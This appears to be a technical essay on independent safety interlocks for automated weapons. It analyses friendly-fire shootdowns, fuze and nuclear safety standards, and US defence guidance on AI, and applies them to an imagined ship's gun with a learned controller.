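Several people could have stopped a launch. Hodges decided to fire, and his team in the combat information centre, the room where the crew follows the battle, could have challenged him. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile, and someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. But the staff's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so only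 a very fast order could have stopped the second one, though a slower order could still have protected the third jet if the ship had gone on to attack it.

### Which safeguards relied on the same information

| Safeguard | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria matched a descending aircraft | Two batteries and a command centre all identified a missile | Crew took two "unknown" jets for cruise missiles |
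| Identification signal | Aircraft did not answer in Mode 4; battery had no Mode 1 codes | Its part in the error is unclear | Ship's IFF system had intermittent faults |
| Shared air picture | Battery had only a relay to headquarters | Links spread the mistake | Link 16 and the radar aircraft had faults |
| Human consent | Crew fired on the computer's classification | Command centre ordered the launch | Captain decided to fire |

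The safeguards overlapped most in the Tornado case. On paper, the battery could launch only if the computer labelled the contact a missile, the contact did not answer the IFF challenge, and the crew consented:

$$\text{launch} = \text{label} \land \text{no reply} \land \text{consent}$$

But the computer used the missing reply as one of its reasons for the label:

$$\text{label} = \text{profile} \land \text{no reply}$$

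A crew with no other information, and with training to trust the system, will consent whenever the label appears. Putting both facts into the first formula leaves

$$\text{launch} = \text{profile} \land \text{no reply}$$

The crew's consent no longer affects the result, and the IFF challenge counts only once, although it seemed to be a separate check. Once the Tornado's descent matched the profile, only its IFF reply could still prevent the launch. The British Board similarly found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

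IFF also tends to fail dangerously. A broken wire in a naval gun's firing circuit stops the gun from firing, but a broken IFF set makes a friendly aircraft look like an enemy. Designers can't fix this by requiring a "hostile" reply before a launch, because no enemy would send one. They can test the equipment often, as the RAF recommended, so that a missing reply is less likely to be caused by a broken set.

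The equipment on the Gettysburg seems to have failed for different reasons. A helicopter landing, for example, was unrelated to stale IFF replies. The common element was the crew's "expectation and false belief", in the investigation's words, that Link 16 and IFF were working. If a crew thinks both systems would show a friendly aircraft, a contact without a friendly tag looks more suspicious than it should. The Tornado's crew had likewise flown home without knowing that their IFF had failed. In both cases, a warning might have prevented the accident even if nobody could repair the fault in time.

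The carrier had a count of the aircraft that had taken off and not yet landed, which did not depend on IFF or radar. An interlock could use that count to block launches at contacts on the carrier's landing approach while any aircraft were still out. This would leave a gap in the defences, because a cruise missile aimed at the carrier might come in through the same airspace. A designer might instead use the count to require a voice check before a launch, which would delay it by seconds.

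### Consent that relies on the machine's picture

Human consent is an independent safeguard only if the person knows something the machine does not, or has time to find out. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol that already included the computer's conclusion, and they had only about a minute to act. Their best source of other information was a relay through a neighbouring battery. Requiring them to press a second button would therefore not have changed the outcome.

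The extra operator control that the Defense Science Board recommended for the Patriot would therefore help only if operators also had better information, which the board also recommended. The Gettysburg case suggests that even both may not be enough. People on the cruiser controlled the launch, and investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain. He had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it.

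The Department of Defense's safety guide allows software to give consent in place of a person, and the same reasoning applies to that software. If it uses the same track and label as the controller, it will approve the controller's mistakes faster than a person would.

A learned classifier could make the crew's job harder. The Patriot's criteria were written down, so the army could in principle have warned its crews that a friendly aircraft descending towards them might appear as an anti-radiation missile. With a learned classifier, testers would have to look for such cases by flying aircraft past it. The investigators do not describe learned classification in any of these shootdowns, so the cases do not show how crews would treat a learned classifier's labels.

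### Training and command

The Navy attributes the Gettysburg shootdown mostly to human factors. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of integrated training, cohesion across the strike group, and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Officials stressed that the shootdown was preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

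The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before it shot down a friendly aircraft, and it took no part in planning that day's attack. The carrier air wing's air defence briefing did not reach every unit. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but also concluded that action at multiple levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

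An interlock cannot make up for a crew not knowing which friendly aircraft are returning. A well-drilled crew may also make mistakes if its training covered the wrong situations. The British Board described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents that covers the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. It also covers the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The case is a fair warning against ending an investigation at the last person who made a decision. The Gettysburg investigation went further and recorded the equipment faults in detail, but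 the Navy's short public summary comes close to stopping at that person.

The two explanations are compatible. A crew that had spent more time with the strike group might have expected the returning jets, and a crew that did not expect them might have recognised them with a working IFF display. CNAS, a Washington think tank, described the causes of the Patriot shootdowns as "a complex mix of human and machine failures" (2017). An interlock designer needs to know which of the human failures would recur with better equipment, but neither investigation offers a way to measure that.

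### The F-15Es over Kuwait

The loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in 2026, during the war with Iran, is much harder to use as evidence. They went down at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March (the morning of 2 March in Kuwait), and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many readers would take that to mean a ground-based missile battery, perhaps one like the Patriots of 2003.

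Within days, press reports suggested that a fighter pilot was responsible instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed people who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace. Ryan also notes that the early official statements had not specified whether the missiles came from the ground or the air. CENTCOM's wording may therefore have been accurate but misleading.

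No official finding on the cause appears to have come out by early October 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still records only that CENTCOM reported that friendly fire destroyed three F-15Es. It cautions that its loss count may change for reasons including attribution.

The relevant safeguards depend on who fired. If a ground battery fired, investigators would need to examine its classification criteria and what its crew could see. If a pilot fired, they would ask why the pilot did not identify the F-15Es first. Both types of aircraft carry IFF equipment (The Aviationist, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*, 2026), but it is not public whether the fighter sent a challenge or whether the F-15Es answered. Until that information is public, counts of accidents caused by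 automated air defences should exclude these three aircraft.

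## What design standards require of an independent interlock

Engineers turn some of investigators' findings about failed safeguards into rules for the next weapon. Some of the oldest rules that bear on interlocks concern the *fuze*, the device that controls when a munition's main charge explodes. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a US Army briefing, most safety requirements on fuzes were adopted after soldiers and civilians died. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. The requirement that two independent physical conditions be met before a fuze can arm dates from the Second World War.

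### Two signs of a real launch

The US fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, still requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each of which prevents unintentional arming. They must respond to different *environments*, meaning physical conditions such as acceleration, spin or water flow. For a shell from a rifled gun, a designer might use the acceleration of firing to release one lock and the spin from the rifling to release the other. A shell that falls on the deck gets a jolt but hardly any spin, and one that rolls across the deck turns without the jolt, so neither accident releases both locks.

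Speed and acceleration would be a poor pair, because a shell gets its speed by accelerating and anything that produces one produces the other.

*New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes the Army's plans for the current revision of the standard, five years before it appeared. Designers would have to isolate the safety features from the munition's other processes and use dedicated arming logic. If they could not isolate a feature, every component that enabled it, including software, would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the standard.

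Suppose the interlock on the imaginary ship's gun gets the helicopter's position from tracking software inside the learned controller. Under the fuze rule, the controller would become part of the interlock and would need the same proof of safety as the rest of it. Nobody can supply that proof for a learned controller, so the designer has to find another source for the position.

*Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) gives a similar case. A missile's guidance processor sends the fuze a signal that an accelerometer has measured 10 g for eight seconds after the launch signal. The cable to the launcher has also disconnected. The quiz treats this as an invalid basis for arming, and its multiple-choice reasons include that a launch signal and a disconnected cable are events, not environments, and that the fuze does not sense the acceleration itself. The second reason is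 also an objection to a cam that follows the angle the controller orders instead of the mount's actual angle.

Many electronic fuzes have no movable barrier between the detonator and the main charge, so their safety depends on keeping electrical energy away from the detonator. For these, the minimums Janow lists are two safety features that control three switches, with two separate logic devices. At least one switch must be static (it closes on a steady signal), and at least one must be dynamic (it needs a signal that keeps changing). A short circuit can easily produce a steady voltage but is much less likely to produce the right series of pulses. The gun's interlock could signal "clear" with pulses for the same reason. If its computer froze, the pulses would stop and the gun could not fire.

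The fuze rules give little protection, however, when a learned controller orders a shot at the wrong target. If the controller fires at the ship's own helicopter, the shell accelerates and spins, both locks release, and the fuze arms. The locks are independent when someone drops the shell, but a single order to fire produces the conditions that release both. Only the arming delay might help, and only if the helicopter is very close. A designer who calls two safeguards independent therefore has to specify the hazard for which that is true.

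*MIL-STD-1901A* covers an earlier step, the ignition of a munition's propulsion, such as the motor of the Harpoon that the Peder Skram launched without its key. The ignition system must not be susceptible to common-mode failures (several parts failing in the same way), must have no single point of failure before arming starts, and must delay arming as long as operations allow. These rules make it harder for a fault to launch a missile, but they do not require a check on where it is going.

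### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability in nuclear weapons

US nuclear weapons have much stricter requirements. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) gives the usual limits on the probability of inadvertent detonation as one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal environments and one in a million per exposure to an abnormal environment, such as a fire. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of these weapons, defines three design principles for meeting such limits.

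*Isolation* means using barriers and exclusion regions to separate critical parts of the weapon from energy that could set them off. In the ship's gun, the equivalent is a physical gap between the firing supply and the primer, which would stop stray voltage from a damaged cable. The barrier also needs a way to let intended firing energy through, because the weapon could not work without it.

*Incompatibility* makes that way through hard to open by accident. It means using energy or information that nothing will duplicate inadvertently. For example, the gun might need a 24-bit code to connect the firing supply. The chance that a random pattern of 24 bits matches is

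$$2^{-24} \approx \frac{1}{16.8\text{ million}}$$

This protection is weaker if a faulty circuit can send repeated patterns. At 1,000 random patterns a second, it would produce the code after about 4.7 hours on average, so the receiver should lock after one wrong pattern.

Unlike random noise, a learned controller can send the correct code with a mistaken request to fire. This will happen if designers store the code in the controller's computer and let its software send it with every request, including a request to fire at the helicopter. The code protects against the controller's mistakes only if it comes from somewhere else, such as the officer's panel, over a cable that bypasses the controller.

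*Inoperability* means that parts of the weapon cannot function. Designers of a nuclear weapon can include a component that fails permanently in an accident before heat damages the other safety features. Similarly, the gun's firing circuit could include a link that melts at a temperature the interlock's switch can survive, so a fire would disable the gun before it disabled the interlock. The ship would then have one fewer gun during an attack, a drawback that does not arise for a nuclear weapon in storage.

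Independence supports all three principles. Brewer describes the aim as several layers of safety features with independent causes of failure, so that engineers can predict how safe the whole system will be. Three layers that each fail once in a thousand times will all fail together once in a billion times only if no single cause disables more than one of them.

The nuclear principles apply only partly to a gun with a learned controller. They work best against fire, impact and stray electricity, whose effects engineers can predict from physics and chemistry. A wrong command from a learned controller is electrically identical to a right one. Isolation and incompatibility can still force the command through a checkpoint, but the checkpoint needs a way to detect that the command is wrong.

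### Late power and two messages

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide deals with AI directly. It covers unmanned systems, so a gun on a crewed warship might fall outside it, but its precepts are easy to apply if the gun mount counts as the unmanned system.

Under design safety precept 4, designers should prevent unintended firing by isolating the platform's power from the weapon's initiation circuits until there is an intent to fire. The guide gives the example of a defensive system that detects a false radar image and releases energy because nothing isolated the power source.

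This helps less the longer the power stays on. Suppose the gun's controller makes a hazardous request about once every 100 hours, at random times. The chance of such a request while the firing supply is connected is about 0.17% if the officer connects it for ten minutes, and about 8% if it stays on for an eight-hour watch. A crew that expects only seconds of warning before a missile arrives may have to leave the supply on for the whole watch, and the precept then gives much less protection.

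The guide also calls for at least two independent messages in the proper sequence, with separate messages for arming and firing. Each message should result from a distinct action by the control entity (a person or software). A single corrupted message or accidental button press should then be unable to fire the weapon. The weapon should also respond only to messages that carry its own identifier.

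Requiring two messages protects less if the learned controller sends both. If it mistakes a harbour crane for a missile, it can send the arming message and then the firing message, both with the correct identifier. The guide partly addresses this by advising that both messages should not originate within the launching platform, though the wording leaves it unclear whether one of them may. On the ship, the officer's panel could send the arming message and the controller the firing message. But once the officer has armed the gun, only the controller's message is needed to fire it. The guide suggests considering a time of validity for safety-significant commands, and an arming message that expired after, say, ten minutes would limit how long the controller could fire the gun without the officer arming it again.

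Precept 4 also states, more strongly, that AI functionality cannot control systems such as ordnance and rocket motor initiation circuits. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with any gun that fires when a learned controller sends a firing request. A more workable reading allows the controller to send the request, but requires that the circuit that puts voltage on the primer contain no learned software and also depend on conditions the controller cannot set. The imaginary gun would comply on that reading, provided that "armed", "authorised" and "clear" all come from outside the controller.

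### Partitioned software

Precept 9 calls for appropriate physical and functional partitioning of safety-significant software, partly to protect it from the rest of the system. The guide describes a research aircraft whose flight control computer crashed during a ground test the day before a flight. Code with no safety role had overwritten safety-significant data in memory. The same kind of fault in the gun could let the controller's image-processing program overwrite the angles of the no-fire zone.

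Designers can prevent this to different degrees. They can give the two programs separate areas of memory on one processor, but a fault in the processor can still affect both. They can also use two processors. In the guide's example of an unmanned ground vehicle, the checks that prevent rollovers run on a different processor from the autonomous navigation. For the gun, a separate processor in its own box with its own cooling would be better still.

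Partitioning also reduces the work of checking the interlock. If developers retrain the controller, they do not need to inspect the interlock's code again, since it has not changed, but they do need to measure coverage again.

A partition stops one program from changing another's memory, but it does not check the messages between them. The controller could send the interlock a correctly formatted message containing the wrong bearing, and the interlock would use it. To be independent, the gun's interlock needs its own position sensors as well as its own processor.

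### Single and common causes of failure

Precept 10 covers failures that partitioning does not prevent. Designers of an unmanned system should minimise single-point, common-mode and common-cause failures that lead to high or serious risks. "Minimise" is a weaker requirement than that of MIL-STD-1901A, which rules out some of these failures altogether, but it is more realistic for a complicated system because almost any two devices on a ship have something in common.

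Janow notes that components with a common cause of failure may fail in different ways, and that common-mode failures may have different causes. Suppose a gun has two interlock switches in series. If a fire welds one switch closed and melts the other open, the failures share a cause, but the open switch still keeps the gun from firing. If corrosion shorts one switch and a loose wire bypasses the other, the causes differ, but current can now get past both. The second case is more dangerous, and a designer who looks only for shared causes would miss it.

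The guide recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent firing by itself. In the gun, these could be the mechanical cam and an electronic no-fire zone. Janow's list for fuzes includes "subverted safety testing", in which engineers defeat a safety feature to see whether the others still work. A crew could do the same by disabling the electronic zone before running the voltmeter test on the cam.

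Another recommendation is to store safety-significant data in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before using them. This would detect a bit that changed in one copy, but not an outline of the ship that was already wrong when it was stored, because the copies would match.

The guide also notes that an unmanned system needs redundant safeguards against failures that a human operator would prevent in a manned one. Developers can easily overlook this when they add a learned controller to an existing gun. The old crew may have checked that the deck was clear before each burst, even though no written requirement told them to. If the new controller does not make this check, and the interlock's designers worked only from the written requirements, the gun can fire without any check that the deck is clear.

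### Deterministic checkpoints

The guide introduces the term *deterministic checkpoint* for a point at which a person or deterministic software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and decides whether to let it continue. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input. Checkpoints range from a human who approves each action to a program that monitors the system while it runs.

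In one version, the checkpoint gives the autonomous function a task, receives a plan, checks it against fixed bounds and authorises it if it passes. The bounds can limit how long and where the function acts, and how it moves the system. According to the guide, these checks are especially necessary when AI carries out a safety-significant function and no human can approve or supervise it in time.

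Suppose the gun's controller proposes a two-second burst while the barrel follows a missile from 70° to 82°. The mast begins at 85° and needs 8° of clearance, so the no-fire zone starts at 77°. A checkpoint that checks only the opening direction would approve the burst, while one that checks the whole plan would reject it or approve it only as far as 77°. Checking the whole plan is an advantage over the cam, which acts only when the barrel reaches the zone.

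But approving a plan does not guarantee that the controller will follow it. If the checkpoint approves a plan to stop at 76° and the controller continues to 82°, the checkpoint will not intervene, because it has already finished its review. The gun therefore still needs the cam or another monitor that acts during the burst.

The guide's main argument for deterministic checkpoints is that engineers can verify and validate them. This is reasonable, but simplicity makes them easy to check, not determinism. A learned controller with fixed parameters can also be deterministic and still have far too many possible inputs to test. A useful checkpoint is therefore both deterministic and simple. A deterministic checkpoint can still be wrong, since a cam cut for the wrong ship produces the same wrong output every time.

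The information a checkpoint uses matters just as much. In one of the guide's arrangements, the checkpoint forwards the plan and the result of the bounds check to a human for a final decision. If both describe the helicopter as a missile, the human is in much the same position as the crew that shot down the Tornado. Likewise, a checkpoint that rejects plans when the controller reports low confidence will not catch mistakes the controller makes with high confidence.

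### What the interlock and controller may still share

A designer could follow all these precepts and still leave the gun's two devices with something in common. Under precept 10, the designer would have at least six things to examine in the example.

| Shared item | How one fault could defeat both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A crooked radar antenna shifts the missile and the helicopter alike | Get the helicopter's position from its own radio |
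| Clock | A slow clock makes old positions look recent | Compare the clock with a second one |
| Power | A surge corrupts the controller and welds the interlock's relay closed | Use separate supplies with surge protection |
| Map data | Both rely on drawings that omit a new crane | Survey the no-fire zone from the gun itself |
| Updates | One faulty package changes both programs | Install and test each update separately |
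| Designers | The team overlooks a hazard in both devices | Have outsiders write the interlock's list of hazards |

The clock is perhaps the least obvious. Suppose the helicopter broadcasts its position, timestamped by its own clock. The interlock accepts reports up to one second old and blocks fire within 2° of the reported position. At 2 km from the gun, a helicopter crossing at 60 m/s moves 60 m in a second, or about 1.7°, so the 2° margin is just enough.

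Now suppose the ship's clock is three seconds slow, and the radio link has been interrupted so that the latest report is really 3.5 seconds old. The interlock calculates the report's age as 0.5 seconds and accepts it. The helicopter has since moved 210 m, or about 6°, and is well outside the blocked band. The controller uses the same clock to match radar contacts with friendly aircraft, so it finds no friendly aircraft at the helicopter's true position and may treat the contact as a missile.

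An interlock can detect this fault simply by treating any report time in the future as an error. When the link is working, a report that is really 0.1 seconds old will appear to come from 2.9 seconds in the future, so this check would detect the slow clock before the link failed. The check would not detect a fast clock, which makes reports look too old. In that case the interlock would reject good reports, and the designer can have it block fire whenever it lacks a valid report.

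Sharing a power supply is less dangerous if the interlock's relay springs open when the power fails, because an outage then prevents the gun from firing, though a surge could still do harm. Janow's list includes a related rule for stored energy in fuzes, that the same source should not both remove a lock and arm the device where practical. Under that rule, the gun's firing circuit and the interlock's relay could not share a supply.

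An update can impair an interlock even when nobody intends to change it. The Department of Defense guide describes how removing a drone's remote-control function can also remove the verification of all communications to it. A corrupted message then goes undetected and makes the software unstable. Similarly, developers might delete an old radar-tracking program from the ship without realising that the interlock depended on it to discard bad data.

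Leaving software unchanged can be a mistake too. The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996, and the guide traces the loss to a module reused from Ariane 4. The module aligned the inertial system on the launch pad and served no purpose in flight. It tried to convert a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The inertial system then sent diagnostic data to the on-board computer, which commanded full nozzle deflections. Similarly, a no-fire margin based on the top speed of a gun's motor would be too small if engineers later fitted a faster motor.

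Shared designers are the hardest problem to deal with, because even a second team may work from the same specification and miss the same hazard. Sandia's process for nuclear weapons includes independent assessments from design and production through dismantlement, and gives the assessors their own funding and management chain. A reviewer of the gun's interlock who reports to the manager responsible for delivering it on time has more reason to accept a doubtful argument. Outside assessors may still share the designers' assumptions if they trained in the same place or read the same accident reports.

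### How binding the rules are

The standards are more binding than the guide. According to the foreword of MIL-STD-1316F, which Lalbahadur reproduces, the standard's safety and arming requirements are "mandatory". In *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026) also describe the fuze requirements as mandatory, but they describe the additional guidance for unmanned aircraft as optional, depending on whether it applies.

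The design precepts in the Department of Defense guide are recommendations that "should influence, but not dictate" a solution. A programme can depart from them if it documents an engineering reason and the appropriate authority accepts any added risk. A contractor could therefore, with approval, leave the interlock and the controller on one processor without breaking a rule. According to the guide, many current unmanned systems also started as prototypes that the military fielded quickly, without an effective safety programme, because they were valuable to troops. The existence of a precept is therefore poor evidence that a weapon in service follows it.

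The fuze standards are changing slowly. As of August 2026, Ostar-Exel and Picinic list revision F of MIL-STD-1316, from 2017, as the latest published version and say that work on revision G has started. MIL-STD-1901A dates from 2002 and is being replaced. Ostar-Exel and Picinic name AI, machine learning, unmanned munitions and hypersonic weapons among the technologies affecting the standards. New guidelines also cover fuzes that an operator controls remotely.

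Meanwhile, approval is supposed to become faster. Ostar-Exel and Picinic cite a July 2025 memo from the US defence secretary that requires weapons boards to respond to requests to arm small drones within 30 days. The deadline does not itself lower the standard, because a board can still refuse a request. But finding a shared clock or a reused module takes time, and a board with a month to reply will rely more on the developer's own analysis.

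US policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Department of Defense guide, it sets guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. Some uses of autonomy need senior review, including any in which the weapon selects people as targets. Under design safety precept 14, which follows from this policy, autonomous functions should engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance. If communications fail, the weapon should not select new targets.

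For the ship's gun, these requirements would affect what the officer authorises and how much testing the gun needs. They constrain the interlock's architecture less than precepts 9 and 10 do. For example, a gun with a single shared radar might pass realistic tests if nobody thought to misalign the antenna.

The guide refers to the directive's 2012 edition, which the department replaced in January 2023, so designers should work from the edition in force rather than the guide's summary. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list no new edition among the policy changes affecting fuzes in 2026, but a briefing on fuzes might not mention one.

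### Required failure rates and measured ones

The fuze standard sets numerical limits on safety system failures. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous revision, the safety system may fail to prevent arming or functioning before someone intentionally starts the arming sequence in no more than one in a million fuzes. For tube-fired munitions, the limit on arming before the munition leaves the tube is one in ten thousand.

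These are requirements, not observations. Engineers must calculate the failure rate and verify it "to the extent practical" by test and analysis. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in a million, they would need $n$ fuzes to pass without a failure, where

$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

Few programmes could destroy three million fuzes to check a failure rate, so they rely largely on *fault tree analysis*, which works back from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it and assigns each fault a probability. The quality of the result depends on where those probabilities come from. Lalbahadur's quiz lists inspection data, past performance and "conservative engineering judgement" among the possible answers. A fault tree also omits any shared cause that nobody thought of, which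 makes the calculated rate too low.

Tests are even further from being able to confirm the nuclear limits, since nobody can observe a billion weapon lifetimes. Brewer emphasizes independent causes of failure partly because they let engineers test each layer to a much less demanding failure rate and combine the results. Confidence in the combined rate then depends on an argument that the layers fail independently, which testing each layer separately does not check.

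Fuzes face fairly stable hazards. Shells fall, heat up and get wet in much the same ways from year to year, so experience with one design is useful for the next. But the hazards facing the gun's interlock can change whenever developers retrain the controller, so the interlock could meet every requirement in MIL-STD-1316 that has an equivalent for guns and still have an unknown failure rate.

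## Fail-safe and fail-operational design for defensive weapons

Most of the rules in the weapon standards aim to keep a weapon from firing by accident. A gun that never fired would satisfy those rules but leave the ship defenceless. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines minimising failures as keeping unintended engagements acceptably rare while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

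Suppose a missile is approaching the imaginary ship when one of the gun's sensors fails. The gun still has a 70% chance of hitting the missile, and a missile that gets through kills 20 people on average. Shutting the gun down therefore adds 14 expected deaths. If firing with the failed sensor carries a 1% chance of hitting the ship's helicopter, with three people aboard, continuing to fire adds 0.03 expected deaths. All these figures are illustrative. In harbour, with no missile on the way, a gun left running still puts people at risk, so shutting it down is safer.

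### Safe states that change with the mode

Under the Department of Defense guide, an armed weapon can be safe in an engagement but not in storage, because whether a *state* (the condition the system is in) is safe depends on the *mode* (the way people are using it). For the ship's gun, a designer might list the safe states as follows, assuming the mount has a spare train sensor.

| Mode | Safe state | Response if one train sensor fails |
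|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Unloaded, power off | Stay off |
| Transit | Firing supply disconnected | Keep it disconnected and call a technician |
| Engagement | Armed, with the interlock working | Keep firing, using the spare sensor |

The interlock then needs to know the mode, and it must not get that information from the learned controller. Otherwise, a controller that mistakes a harbour crane for a missile might switch the gun to engagement mode and request fire, so the same mistake would create the hazard and relax the safeguard. Having the officer set the mode with a switch on the panel avoids this.

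The guide advises that a system should be in a verified safe state before it changes mode, unless the new mode is safer in the circumstances. After an attack, the gun could go straight to harbour mode, but before entering engagement mode it should confirm that the interlock works. The guide also warns that machines that learn may create new states and even new modes. A table written before the mission would not cover these.

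### Preset responses to a failure

Under design safety precept 11, an unmanned system should move to a preconfigured safe state and mode after any failure that affects safety. The designer can build that state in, or the operator can enter it with the mission settings.

Choosing a suitable safe state is harder than making the system enter it. In one of the guide's examples, the steering cable snapped on an uncrewed boat, which entered its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel. A test of the transition alone would have passed, because the boat entered the state as designed. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative. On an armed boat, the spin would also sweep the gun around the horizon, and a no-fire zone fixed to the boat would protect only the boat.

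In a more encouraging example, a ground vehicle that lost its command signal drove itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed, using its rear obstacle sensors. Its designers had considered what the vehicle could still do without an operator.

A learned controller fitted to an existing gun might not detect that a preset response is needed. According to the guide, a kit added to an older vehicle may have difficulty detecting faults in the vehicle itself. Similarly, if the gun's motor weakened and the barrel began to lag behind the aim orders, the new controller might receive no signal of the lag. A monitor that compared the ordered angle with the measured one would detect it.

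Some protective devices exist only to save the machine. According to the guide, a system under hostile fire should give priority to defending people, even at the risk of catastrophic damage to itself. An attack should therefore override a switch that stops the gun when its motor overheats, but not the no-fire zone around the mast. The designer has to decide beforehand which of the gun's interlocks can be overridden, and some will be hard to classify. A hot barrel, for example, can damage the gun, but it may also set off a round beside the crew.

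### How many checks should agree

A designer who wants the gun to keep firing after a failure can add more checks and combine their results by voting. Suppose up to three devices check whether the helicopter is out of the line of fire, one using its radio reports, one a separate radar and one an infrared camera. Each check permits a hazardous shot with probability 0.01 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.02. Assume the errors are independent, although in practice a shared cause can make several checks fail together.

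If the gun fires only when both of two checks permit it, a hazardous shot gets through only if both are wrong:

$$0.01^2 = 0.0001$$

But a safe shot needs both to be right, so the probability of wrongly blocking it is

$$1 - 0.98^2 = 0.0396$$

With three checks and a rule that any two can permit fire, a hazardous shot gets through if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

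$$3(0.01^2)(0.99) + 0.01^3 = 0.000298$$

The gun wrongly blocks a safe shot if at least two checks block it:

$$3(0.02^2)(0.98) + 0.02^3 = 0.001184$$

The same method gives the other arrangements.

| Checks that must permit fire | Wrongly permits | Wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both of two | 0.0001 | 0.0396 |
| Either of two | 0.0199 | 0.0004 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
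| All three | 0.000001 | 0.0588 |

Going from both of two to two of three roughly triples the wrongly permitted shots but cuts the wrongly blocked ones by a factor of 33. To decide whether that is worthwhile, let $s$ be the share of requests that are hazardous, $D$ the harm from a hazardous shot and $M$ the harm from blocking a needed one. Requiring both of two does less harm overall only if

$$\frac{sD}{(1-s)M} > \frac{0.0396 - 0.001184}{0.000298 - 0.0001} \approx 194$$

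Suppose that during a missile attack one request in 100 is hazardous, a hit on the helicopter kills three people, and each blocked burst leads to one death on average. The left side is then about 0.03, so two of three is much better. In a gunnery exercise, nobody dies if the gun does not fire, so $M$ is close to zero and the designer should require both of two, or even all three.

Two-of-three voting is hard to reconcile with precept 10's requirement for two independent features, because no single check can prevent firing if the other two allow it. It is better to count the whole vote as one feature and add another in series, such as an arming switch on the officer's panel.

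A device must also count the votes. If it wrongly permits one hazardous shot in 1,000, it lets through more of them than errors in the checks do. An electrician can avoid a separate counter by wiring three branches in parallel, each with two switches in series controlled by a different pair of checks. Current then flows only if both checks in at least one pair permit the shot.

These probabilities are for a single request. A learned controller might repeat a refused request ten times a second, and if the checks make fresh errors each time, it gets 100 chances in ten seconds. The chance that a hazardous shot gets through then rises to about 1% if both of two checks must approve it, and about 3% if two of three must. The interlock can limit this by holding each refusal for two seconds, which leaves five chances in the same ten seconds. But a mistaken refusal would also last two seconds, while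 a missile at 300 m/s covers 600 m.

### Four stages of degradation

Voting keeps the interlock available, but the controller may fail too. If it does, the gun can move through stages in which it does progressively less, rather than shutting down at once. The triggers in this example are illustrative.

| Stage | Parts it needs | Trigger for leaving it | Who may restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned aiming | Radar, camera, controller's computer | Aim orders stop for 0.2 seconds, or differ too far from the written program's | The officer, after a self-test |
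| Written aiming | Radar, a separate computer | Radar track is lost | The officer, once the radar has passed a check |
| Human-directed fire | Optical sight, hand controls | The gunner loses sight of the target, or the interlock fails | The officer, after a test of the interlock |
| Weapon off | Nothing | None | A technician and the officer together |

The written program might assume that the missile keeps a constant velocity. It would then be less accurate against a missile that weaves, which is presumably why the navy bought a learned controller. This also makes it difficult to set the threshold for abandoning learned aiming. If the gun stops using it whenever the two programs disagree by 1°, it will do so against weaving missiles, when learned aiming is most useful. If the threshold is 10°, the learned controller can be badly wrong for longer.

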